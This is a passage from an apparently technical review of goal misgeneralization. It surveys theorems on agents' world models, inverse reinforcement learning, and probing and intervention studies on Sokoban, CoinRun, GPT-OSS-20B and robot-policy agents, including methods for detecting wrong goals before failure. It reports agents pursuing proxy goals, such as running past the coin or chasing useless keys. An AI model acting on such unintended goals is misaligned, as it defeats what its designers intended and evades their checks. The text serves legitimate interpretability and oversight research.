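Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its answers would then carry no information. Cifuentes also uses much simpler goals. "At most 6 openings in ten presses" covers 848 of the 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures, and the other option covers the rest. In the simpler version, each option is a single sequence.

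Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states even when the agent can't see them. The best strategy is to make the right first move and then wander at random, which in a finite environment eventually produces the required attempts. An agent could do this in a world where every state looks the same, and it would never find out whether it had succeeded. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal without any information about the hidden states. Goyal and Yadav get a result about observations in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that the environment resets between episodes, so an observer can recreate a history and question the agent repeatedly.

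The most useful of these papers for understanding goal misgeneralization is *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which proves what Nayebi calls selection theorems. They start from low average regret, where regret is the share of the best achievable success that an agent gives up. An agent may therefore do badly on some tasks as long as it does well on average. The tasks are bets on whether an outcome will follow a given series of actions. If $m$ is the distance between the outcome's true probability and one half, and $w$ is the probability that the agent places the worse bet, its regret is

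$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

Good performance requires an agent to get the clear cases right but barely constrains its choices in the close ones. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 0.8, so that $m = 0.3$ and the fraction is 0.75. A regret of 0.03 then means the agent places the worse bet only 4% of the time. If the outcome has a probability of 0.51, the same regret allows the worse bet 76.5% of the time.

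The same reasoning shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose the robot waits at the same closed lift on two afternoons, with identical camera images, but on the second it has just passed an "out of order" sign downstairs. It should bet confidently that the doors will open on the first afternoon and that they won't on the second. If its memory is in the same state both times, it makes the same bet and loses expected reward on at least one afternoon. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret can't have the same memory state for both histories in many such pairs. From these bets, an observer can tell only whether a probability is above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, the observer has to offer bets against lotteries with various known odds.

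Nayebi stresses that the results are relative to the tasks. An agent has to preserve the distinctions that its tasks test, but no theorem of this kind can show that it must preserve any others. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for agents that act in several environments without being told which one they are in. It shows that if two environments call for incompatible actions at a state that every good policy is likely to pass through, a near-optimal agent's memory at that state must differ between the two environments. If the same actions are best in both, the agent can treat the environments as one. Even a memory that separates the environments need not contain enough for an observer to decode their transition functions.

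An agent's knowledge can therefore be very uneven. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for a suboptimal deterministic agent that acts on the current state alone, no bound on the failure rate below 100% holds across goals of every depth. They propose certifying an agent's model one transition at a time. Such an agent might accurately model the few transitions its goals depend on and be badly wrong about everything else.

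In ordinary CoinRun training, the coin's position never changes which action is best once the agent is heading right, so these results don't imply that it must register the coin. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels creates some pressure to register it. In Nayebi's setting, if 2% of the tested pairs of histories require opposite bets and the agent merges them, the guaranteed loss is less than 1%. The comparison is loose, because CoinRun is not a series of bets. Still, 2% of such levels made a clear difference to Langosco and colleagues' agents, so training can respond to an incentive that seems very small in theory.

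### What adapting to a changed environment requires

Richens and Everitt had earlier studied an agent with one fixed objective in a changing environment, which is closer to the situation where goals misgeneralize. The changes are interventions such as moving an object, adding noise to a measurement or fixing a variable's value. If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of these changes, its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its objective. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

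They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to make good decisions at once, without trial and error. Doing so on many different wards requires a good approximation of how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another, because correlations learned on the old ward would mislead the doctor.

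Adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in an old one. Richens and colleagues show this with an example in which one feature of a state influences another feature of the same state. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal using only the transition function, but it can't tell from that function which feature influences the other. It needs to know this only if someone interferes with one of the features.

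This seems to favour the rival hypothesis, that better knowledge of the environment leads an agent to the intended goal, but the theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must do well under a large set of changes that together affect every variable in the environment. The theorem also takes the agent's objective as given and requires that its decision not affect the environment. This last condition rules out nearly every game and robot. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be dropped, and Yamin and colleagues credit Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result to sequential decisions in 2025.

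The more important reason is that adaptation here means continued success at a given objective, which the theorem doesn't require to be the one the designer intended. An agent that heads for the right-hand end of a level however the level is changed has adapted perfectly by the standard of its own goal. It needs a causal model of whatever affects its progress to the right, which may not include the coin. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a causal model is enough to work out good policies for any objective defined on the variables it covers. So a robot with a good causal model of the building has what it needs to deliver well either to the blue door or to the address on the label.

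### Environment, goal and policy

Richens and colleagues picture the environment, the goal and the policy as the corners of a triangle, in which any two help to find the third. Planning starts from an environment model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and an environment model and infers the goal. Their own method starts from a policy and a set of goals and recovers the environment model. An environment model by itself describes what would follow from each action but does not rank the outcomes.

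Imagine a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a coin in one of them. The agent is in cell $x$ and the coin is in cell $c$. The agent can move left or right, and the end walls stop it. The transition function is

$$\text{right: } x\to\min(x+1,\,5),\qquad \text{left: } x\to\max(x-1,\,1),\qquad c\to c.$$

One possible goal is to reach the coin, with a reward of 1 when $x = c$. Another is to reach the right-hand end, with a reward of 1 when $x = 5$. An episode ends when the agent reaches either. The transition function is the same for both goals because neither appears in it. If the designer keeps the coin in cell 5 throughout training, the goals also give the same rewards and have the same best policy, which is to move right.

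| Agent's cell | Coin's cell | Best move for "reach the coin" | Best move for "reach the right end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 5 | right | right |
| 3 | 4 | right | right |
| 3 | 1 | left | right |

Even an observer who had extracted the transition function from the agent perfectly would not know what the agent will do in the last row. Some changes don't reveal the difference either. If the coin is in cell 4, an agent heading for the end collects the reward by accident on the way.

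The agent might also value both, the coin at $w$ and the end at $1-w$, for any $w$ between 0 and 1. In training, it gets both together, for a total value of $w + (1-w) = 1$ whatever $w$ is. Infinitely many goals therefore fit the training data perfectly, and exact knowledge of the corridor rules out none of them.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

This problem arises throughout inverse reinforcement learning. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into a harmless part and a serious one. An agent will behave the same whether four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 or rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets differ only in their units, so an observer loses nothing by not knowing which is the true one. A constant reward is a special case, because it makes all behaviour equally good and so fits whatever an observer sees.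 They call these problems representational.

The ambiguity is serious when two different goals lead to the same actions in the environment where the agent is observed. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because more experiments can remove it. In their example, an agent in a small grid always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It may want only $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square $y$ and go through $y$ whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that $y$ also attracts the agent. Another layout shows that it prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away.

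An experimenter with complete control over the transition function can find the reward of every state to any desired accuracy. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent changes its choice. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter, who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that watched the agent in a single layout misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

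The same approach works in the corridor. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 and a reward loses a tenth of its value with each further step. From cell 3, the coin and the end are equally far away, so an agent that goes left has $w$ above 0.5. From cell 4, the coin is three steps away and the end is one, so the agent goes left only if $0.81w$ exceeds $1-w$, which requires $w$ above about 0.55. An agent that goes left from cell 3 and right from cell 4 therefore has $w$ between 0.5 and about 0.55.

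Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun tests, with the moved coin and the passable end wall, were experiments of this kind. They are limited as a way of predicting failures, because the experimenter learns the goal by making the agent fail under observation and must already have thought of the feature to change. This is much better than finding out after deployment, but inspecting the agent's environment model would be more valuable if it could suggest what to change.

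Knowing an agent's environment model can also help an observer interpret its behaviour. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in the environment as it really is, but an agent with a mistaken model may act on a sensible goal and appear to have a strange one. The keys-and-chests agent, which sometimes chased the on-screen display of the keys it had collected, may be an example. If it understood the display, it must have valued that corner of the screen, but it seems much more likely that it mistook the display for more keys and only wanted keys. The policy is the same in either case, so an observer needs to know what the agent has learned about the display to choose between the explanations.

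An agent's goal and observed behaviour likewise don't determine its environment model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two internal models that share an objective and agree on everything an observer has seen. When someone intervenes to fix one variable, the two models imply different best decisions. An observer who knew the goal and had watched the agent in only one set of conditions therefore couldn't predict its decision after the intervention without access to its internal model.

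### What an environment model rules out

An environment model does place one firm constraint on the goal, which is that an agent can't base its actions on a feature it doesn't register. The agent's actions depend on the situation only through its internal state, so if two situations produce the same internal state, the agent has the same probability of taking each action in both.

Behaviour can sometimes prove that an agent registers a feature. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 of the five-cell corridor, the coin is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 5, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either wall. Without information about the coin, the agent can succeed at most half the time. If it succeeds more often over many trials, its internal state must carry that information. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the agent may have no information about the coin, or it may register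 the coin perfectly and go right anyway.

The constraint is weaker in practice than in theory. Features often occur together, so an agent without a true coin detector might still respond to a patch of yellow and reach most coins that way. It could then also reach yellow things that aren't coins. How much the constraint rules out depends on whether the network detects anything that accompanies the feature in the new situations, which may differ from those in which someone examined the network. It is also hard to show that information is absent. If researchers train a probe to read the coin's position from a network's activations and the probe fails, the network may still hold the position in a form the probe can't read.

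How much the constraint helps therefore depends on which features the agent's network registers. The maze agent, for example, usually chose the yellow gem over the red line. If its network registered colour but not shape, the agent could not have pursued "reach the line" once the colours changed, and someone with access to the network could in principle have predicted the failure before the test. If the network registered both, the agent could have pursued either goal, and predicting the failure would have required evidence about which feature controlled its movements.

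## How probes read states, plans and goals inside an agent

Researchers use probes to find out which features an agent's network registers. A probe reads the network's activations, the numbers that its units produce as it runs. To find out which of those features control the agent's movements, researchers use interventions, which change some of the activations to see how the agent's behaviour responds.

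### Fitting a probe and pushing along it

Suppose researchers want to know whether the delivery robot's network registers which side of the corridor the addressed flat is on. They run the robot through many deliveries and record the activations of one layer at each step as a list of numbers, $g$. They label each recording "left" or "right" from the building's plans. Then they fit a list of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$:

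$$l_k = w_k^\top g,\qquad p(k\mid g)=\frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

The first equation is a linear map that gives each class a score, called a logit. The second, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Fitting adjusts the probe's weights until the correct labels get high probabilities, without changing the robot's own network. For a quantity such as a distance, the researchers fit a linear regression instead. They then test the probe on new deliveries, because successive moments of one delivery are nearly identical and a probe could score well just by matching them to moments used in fitting.

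To intervene, the researchers add the weights for one class to the activations while the robot is running:

$$g' = g+\alpha\,w_k,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Say the logits are 0 for left and 2 for right, so that the probe gives "right" a probability of 0.88. If $w_{\text{left}}^\top w_{\text{left}}=3$ and $w_{\text{right}}^\top w_{\text{left}}=-1$, a push towards "left" with $\alpha=1$ changes the logits to 3 and 1, and the probe now gives "left" 0.88. Arithmetic guarantees that much. The experiment is to see whether the robot turns left.

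### What the controls rule out

A probe can score well even if training has not taught the network the fact being probed. The fact may be plain in the input, so researchers fit a second probe to the raw observation. If that probe does equally well, the network need not have extracted anything. The probe may also be flexible enough to fit almost any labels, so researchers shuffle the labels and try again. In work on language, a probe can succeed by memorizing individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a control task that gives each word a random label. Even a network with random weights mixes its inputs in ways that may help a probe, so researchers also probe an untrained network to see how much of the score comes from that mixing.

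Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used all three controls on IRIS and DIAMOND, two trained simulators that predict what will happen next in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The scores are values of $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. In Breakout, linear probes found the paddle's position with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in both simulators. But so did a probe on the raw pixels, so that result tells us almost nothing about the simulators. The ball's horizontal position is more informative:

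| Where the probe looked | $R^2$ for the ball's horizontal position |
|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 |

Most of the information the probe read from IRIS was already present before the part of the network that makes predictions. Probing the component that compresses each frame gave 0.83. The probe therefore shows that IRIS encodes where the ball is, but gives much less evidence about whether it has learned how balls move.

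Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses the information, since a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. A better test would check whether the predicted ball moved the way the push implied.

### Reading a plan in a box-pushing game

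*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that probes can find a plan. The agent in the paper plays Sokoban, a puzzle where it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. It can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is model-free and has no built-in search procedure. Its network is convenient to probe because each of its three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board.

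For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers can label a square only after the episode has finished, because the labels depend on what the agent goes on to do. A probe that reads one square of one layer has only 160 weights (32 for each of five classes), so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.

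The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights all five classes equally. For the agent's steps, the probes averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the layer, compared with 0.23 for a probe on the raw observation. For box pushes, they averaged 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.25.

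That comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because one square of the raw board shows only what is on that square. When both probes took a 3 by 3 patch as input, the raw-observation scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the scores of about 0.89 and 0.94 for the probes on the network.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the "never" direction to the squares along the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer. Random directions of similar size worked about 30% of the time, with very wide variation. Interventions on box routes succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of trials at the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random directions.

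In another set of 200 levels, the agent failed every time because it immediately pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it needed to use. It solved most of these levels when it stood still for a few steps first, which gave its network longer to compute. Directly changing the plan inside its network could also make it succeed. Decoded plans generally became more accurate during such pauses, and the agent began to benefit from pausing at about the point in training when probes could first read its plans.

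Probing can also give a negative result. Bush and colleagues looked for a different kind of plan, a list of the actions to take at each of the next ten steps. Probes for this list did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes.

A readable plan would be very useful for predicting a wrong goal. If the delivery robot had one, an observer could see its route to the blue door before it set off. But a plan covers only one situation, and in the training corridors both goals lead to the same route, so a plan read there would not show which goal the robot had learned.

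### A language model's map, and a key it didn't need

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a map and a plan inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. It received the whole grid as text, with instructions specifying where to go.

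The probe took the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model started to reason, along with the coordinates of a cell. It then classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. A small neural network probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, with a best score of 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe classified 39.1% correctly on those grids.

Arghal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model stores the map non-linearly. That may be right, but the linear probe couldn't have mapped scattered walls correctly however the model stored them. It adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates, so within any one grid it can assign each class only to a single convex region.

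The better probe found 83% to 99% of goal cells and 72% to 100% of agent cells, depending on grid size, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring cells and missed many of the walls. When it had to choose one cell for the agent and one for the goal, it picked the exact cell less often as the grids grew from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, though on average it stayed within two steps of the correct cell. The decoded map's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move.

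Researchers can use a decoded map to check whether a bad move was a sensible response to a mistaken belief. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. This suggests that many failures came from a poor map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Overall, however, the model's moves matched the best moves on the real grid more often (87%) than those on the decoded one (82.5%). Moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid, so some of the map's errors must come from the probe rather than the model.

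Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got the first five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before reasoning. Random guessing would do so only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline, because real paths often continue in a straight line and a decoder could learn that without reading any plan.

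The result most relevant to goals came from watching the model rather than probing it. In some grids, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key.

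Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues saw similar behavior in an agent that collected more keys than it could use. In this case, however, the intended goal came from a prompt, and the model nearly always reached it when the useless key was the only distraction. The result is better evidence that an attraction to keys competed with the intended goal than that it replaced that goal.

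The map probe had no class for keys, so the study doesn't show how the model represented the key that attracted it. The class labelled "goal" records only the model's belief about where the goal square is, so the probe could produce exactly the same map from a model whose goal was to reach the key.

### Subgoals in a model that predicts other agents

Training a probe to detect a goal requires examples in which the goal varies and the researchers know what it is. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) had such examples in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained sequence models to predict the behaviour of expert agents that visited coloured cells in a set order. The models were given observations and actions, but never which cells an expert was heading for.

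The grid-world version had four possible subgoals, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Linear probes identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards. Perfect accuracy was probably impossible, since an expert's first few steps are often consistent with several destinations. The probe's confidence in the correct subgoal rose as the expert moved.

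The model could also act on the experts' subgoals itself. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a linear controller for each subgoal, which altered the activations halfway through the network. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the model had a high success rate on sequences that were longer than any in its training and had the subgoals in new orders.

Training the model for more than 100,000 steps made the subgoals harder to read near its output layer, but longer training generally made the controllers work better on the new tasks. A falling probe score therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the information. The last layers may have become more specialized in choosing the next action, which would also fit the blurrier map that Arghal and colleagues found after reasoning.

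### Is the fact in the network, and does the network use it?

The most basic objection to probes is that a flexible one may compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the agent. This objection applies to the map probe on GPT-OSS-20B, because the probe had 1,024 hidden units and no comparison with a similar probe on the raw grid was published. It applies less to the plan decoder. The researchers tried decoders of three sizes, and the largest was not consistently the best, though it would be expected to be if the decoder were solving the maze. The objection applies least to the Sokoban probes, which have only 160 weights each.

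Another check is to compare a probe with one trained on shuffled labels. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed $\pi_{0.5}$, one of the robot policies that tend to reach for an object's old position, for how much of a task was left. Probes trained on true labels did much better than equally flexible probes trained on shuffled ones, so the activations contained something related to progress. But shuffling can't show exactly what a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites studies in which very accurate probes had picked up on the format of the task instead of the intended fact.

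A network may also encode information and never use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could read little there. A good probe score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to affect the answer. Similarly, the robot policies encoded the requested object but reached for the usual one, and the maze-running network tracks the cheese but often goes elsewhere.

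Intervening on an agent's activations can test whether the agent uses what a probe reads. This worked well in Sokoban but less well elsewhere. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first-layer activations of $\pi_{0.5}$ towards those for being further along in the task. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those of a later stage. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying them at one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts.

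The network may still use the information despite these failures, because it may store copies in several places. Arghal and colleagues could change the move by replacing the activations at every layer at once, provided they did so at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. The second result is not very surprising, because copying every layer's activations just before the action also copies most of the decision.

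### From states to dynamics

A network can represent the current state of its environment without being able to predict what an action will do. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for when a network uses an internal state of the world, but explicitly leave the effects of actions to later work. A network could meet these criteria without having the approximate transition function that Richens and colleagues require.

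One response is to probe for changes. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) trained probes on a robot policy to predict how its representation of the scene would differ some steps later. Predicting the later scene itself would be too easy because it looks so much like the present one. This gets closer to dynamics, but it covers only what follows from the actions the robot is about to take, while a transition function also covers the actions it doesn't take.

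A better response is to look at the weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent with nearly the same design as Bush and colleagues' agent. They found that individual channels hold the planned moves, one direction per channel, so no probe is needed to read them. The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time in the direction of the move, so in effect they encode how each action changes a position. At walls and other obstacles, negative values stop the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge.

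Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a learned transition model. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its action as intended in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits along a probe's direction. The study is the best evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model can still learn some dynamics, but it required close inspection of one small and unusually tidy network.

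Results for larger systems are less encouraging. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) probed current world models and concluded that their training objectives do not produce faithful dynamics. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how a model adapts to small new tasks whose answers depend only on the hypothesized state, instead of reading that state from the model's internals. If an agent accepts goals as inputs, researchers can also avoid probing by recovering transition probabilities from its choices.

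### Probes under distribution shift

The most important objection to probes for goal misgeneralization is that they have a training distribution too. Suppose researchers train a probe to find the addressed flat, using only the corridors in which the robot learned. The addressed flat always has the blue door there, so the probe may learn to find blue doors. It will then score perfectly on new deliveries in those corridors and fail in the building with doors of every colour. The researchers could wrongly conclude from the perfect score that the robot reads labels, when both the robot and the probe had learned to rely on the blue door.

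Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe for task progress that had an $R^2$ of 0.95 on ordinary data. When they changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple but kept the scene the same, the probe's output hardly changed. It had apparently learned to measure how far along the scene looked, regardless of the robot's instructions. They trained another probe, at a different layer, on examples with changed instructions, which they labelled as showing no progress. That probe did respond to the instruction, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data was only 0.33. They attribute the drop partly to the rough labels and partly to the layer.

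A probe that has found the right fact may still fail on new kinds of input. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task did badly on another, but new probes trained on the second task did well. The information was still in the network, but its relation to the activations had changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes struggle with long inputs and with conversations of several turns.

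Training a fresh probe after the shift is therefore a good check on whether the information has disappeared. Its drawback for predicting failures is that researchers must already have examples of the new situation, though they don't need to let the agent fail in it. A few hundred recordings of the robot looking at corridors with mixed doors, without delivering any parcels, might be enough.

Few of the studies tested their probes this way:

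| System | Ordinary test of the probe | Test out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | New levels of the same kind | Plans shown for a few altered levels, without scores |
| GPT-OSS-20B | New grids of the same sizes | None for the probes; the grids with keys tested only behaviour |
| IRIS and DIAMOND | Other frames of the same games | None |
| Sequence model with subgoals | Expert behaviour of the same kind | None for the probes; the controllers met new tasks |
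| $\pi_{0.5}$ | New runs of the same tasks | Changed instructions, unseen tasks and distorted images |

The tests on $\pi_{0.5}$ are the most thorough, and Bhardwaj and colleagues also used the probe to detect failures. If a robot gets stuck, the probe's progress reading stops advancing and falls behind the elapsed time. This method was competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures, but it suits capability failures. If a robot smoothly fetched the wrong object, the probe would presumably still show good progress, especially if its reading does not depend on the instruction.

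Bush and colleagues applied probes trained on ordinary Sokoban levels to altered levels unlike any the agent had met, which is closer to what predicting a wrong goal would require. The decoded plans still connected boxes to targets when there were five or six boxes, and even when the agent was missing from the board. When a new wall blocked a route, the plan changed to go around it. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples. Without scores, we can't tell how typical these examples are. The agent also had no known proxy goal, so there was no known wrong goal for the probes to reveal.

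## The CoinRun agent, which may not represent the coin at all

Unlike the Sokoban agent, the CoinRun agent has a well-documented wrong goal, but the evidence about its internal state is mostly indirect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the agent would do better if it could ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. Help raised its score, but the agent usually asked only after it had passed the coin. When the researchers looked for the reason, they concluded that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all.

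### Asking an expert for help

Trinh and colleagues trained one agent on standard levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and another, the expert, on levels where the coin could be anywhere. They then ran the first agent on levels with moved coins, using 1,000 random seeds for each experiment. A fixed rule ran alongside this agent, which had not learned to ask for help, and whenever the rule fired, the expert chose the action for that step. The game had no penalty for using the expert, so the fair comparison was between rules that fired equally often.

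Five of the rules used the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions. They fired when the top action had a low probability or a low logit, when the action the agent actually chose had a low probability or a low logit, or when the whole distribution had high entropy:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\log \pi(a\mid o),$$

where $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.17.

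The researchers set the thresholds using standard levels. For the agent to ask roughly 20% of the time, they chose a threshold that its uncertainty had exceeded in 20% of its steps on those levels. On the levels with moved coins, the agent exceeded each threshold almost exactly as often as in training. So moving the coin apparently made the agent no less sure of its actions overall, which was a bad sign for any rule that relied on its uncertainty.

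All five rules still did better than the agent without help, even when they rarely fired, and none was significantly better than the others. But they fired mostly at the far right wall and rarely when the agent met the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have registered that there was no coin at the wall. If so, the network must represent the coin in some form, which would count against their later conclusion. A simpler explanation is that the agent's action probabilities at the wall may have been uncertain just because nothing had trained them. In training, the episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to choose an action after arriving there.

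Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and treats a new observation as anomalous if it lands far from the centre. When given the raw image, the detector barely outperformed the five rules, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when given the activations of the agent's penultimate layer instead.

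But asking at random did about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than the five rules. Random requests occur throughout the level, so some come before the agent has missed the coin. The detector that used the agent's activations also triggered requests throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin. The detector's advantage over the five rules probably came from making requests earlier, which requires no information about coins.

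Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 such methods in 19 environments. Asking at random again did surprisingly well, and no method ranked first in more than three environments. Rules based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 of the 19, so the ranking from the first study doesn't hold generally. Their CoinRun test made the levels harder instead of moving the coin, so it is better evidence about lost skills than about wrong goals.

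### Looking for the coin in the agent's activations

To find out how much better the requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper decided whether the original agent or the expert would act. One helper received the raw image, and the other only the activations of the agent's penultimate layer. This method can't be used to prepare for an unknown shift, because it trains on the shift itself, but it is a rough test of what the activations contain. If they carried the coin's position, the second helper could have learned to use it.

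Both helpers did far better than every other method and even beat the expert playing alone. They did so in different ways:

| What the helper received | Share of steps with a request, coin present | Share of steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the raw image consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The other tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the levels had the coin on a ledge, so asking there worked well without any information about coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations don't capture the coin. They attribute this to PPO, the algorithm that trained the agent, which they say ignores whatever is not immediately relevant to reward.

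That may be right, but the test is much weaker than a probe for the coin, which they did not train. Asking near ledges already earned more than the expert could earn alone, so the helper had little to gain from also finding the coin. The figures in the table are also ambiguous, because the second helper asked less than half as often when the coin was present. Scenes with a coin may differ in other ways, such as how many ledges they contain, or the activations may contain some information about the coin.

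The choice of layer matters too. If the network discards information about the coin, it will have done so by the penultimate layer, which sits just before the action scores, but an earlier layer could still represent the coin. When Zhang probed the DIAMOND simulator for the ball's position in Breakout, the $R^2$ was as low as −1.45 in the early stages of the network and 0.81 in the middle.

Still, there are good reasons to expect an actor to discard a coin that never affects its choices. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The most compressed representation that allows perfect decisions has two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". It contains nothing about which parts are on the line or what comes next. By the same logic,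 the smallest representation that allows perfect play in standard CoinRun has one state for each action and doesn't represent the coin.

Real networks are not compressed that far, but Garcin and colleagues found a tendency in this direction in PPO agents on Procgen. They compared agents whose actor and critic share a representation with agents whose actor and critic have separate ones. They measured mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. A separate actor's representation had 96% less information linking one moment to the next than a shared representation, while a separate critic's had 324% more. The separate actor's also had 20% less information about which training level it was in. These measures are general, and none tracks a particular object. But they suggest that an agent's information about dynamics may be mostly in its critic, and that failing to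 find something in the actor is weak evidence that the agent as a whole lacks it.

### The critic values the wall and the actor runs through it

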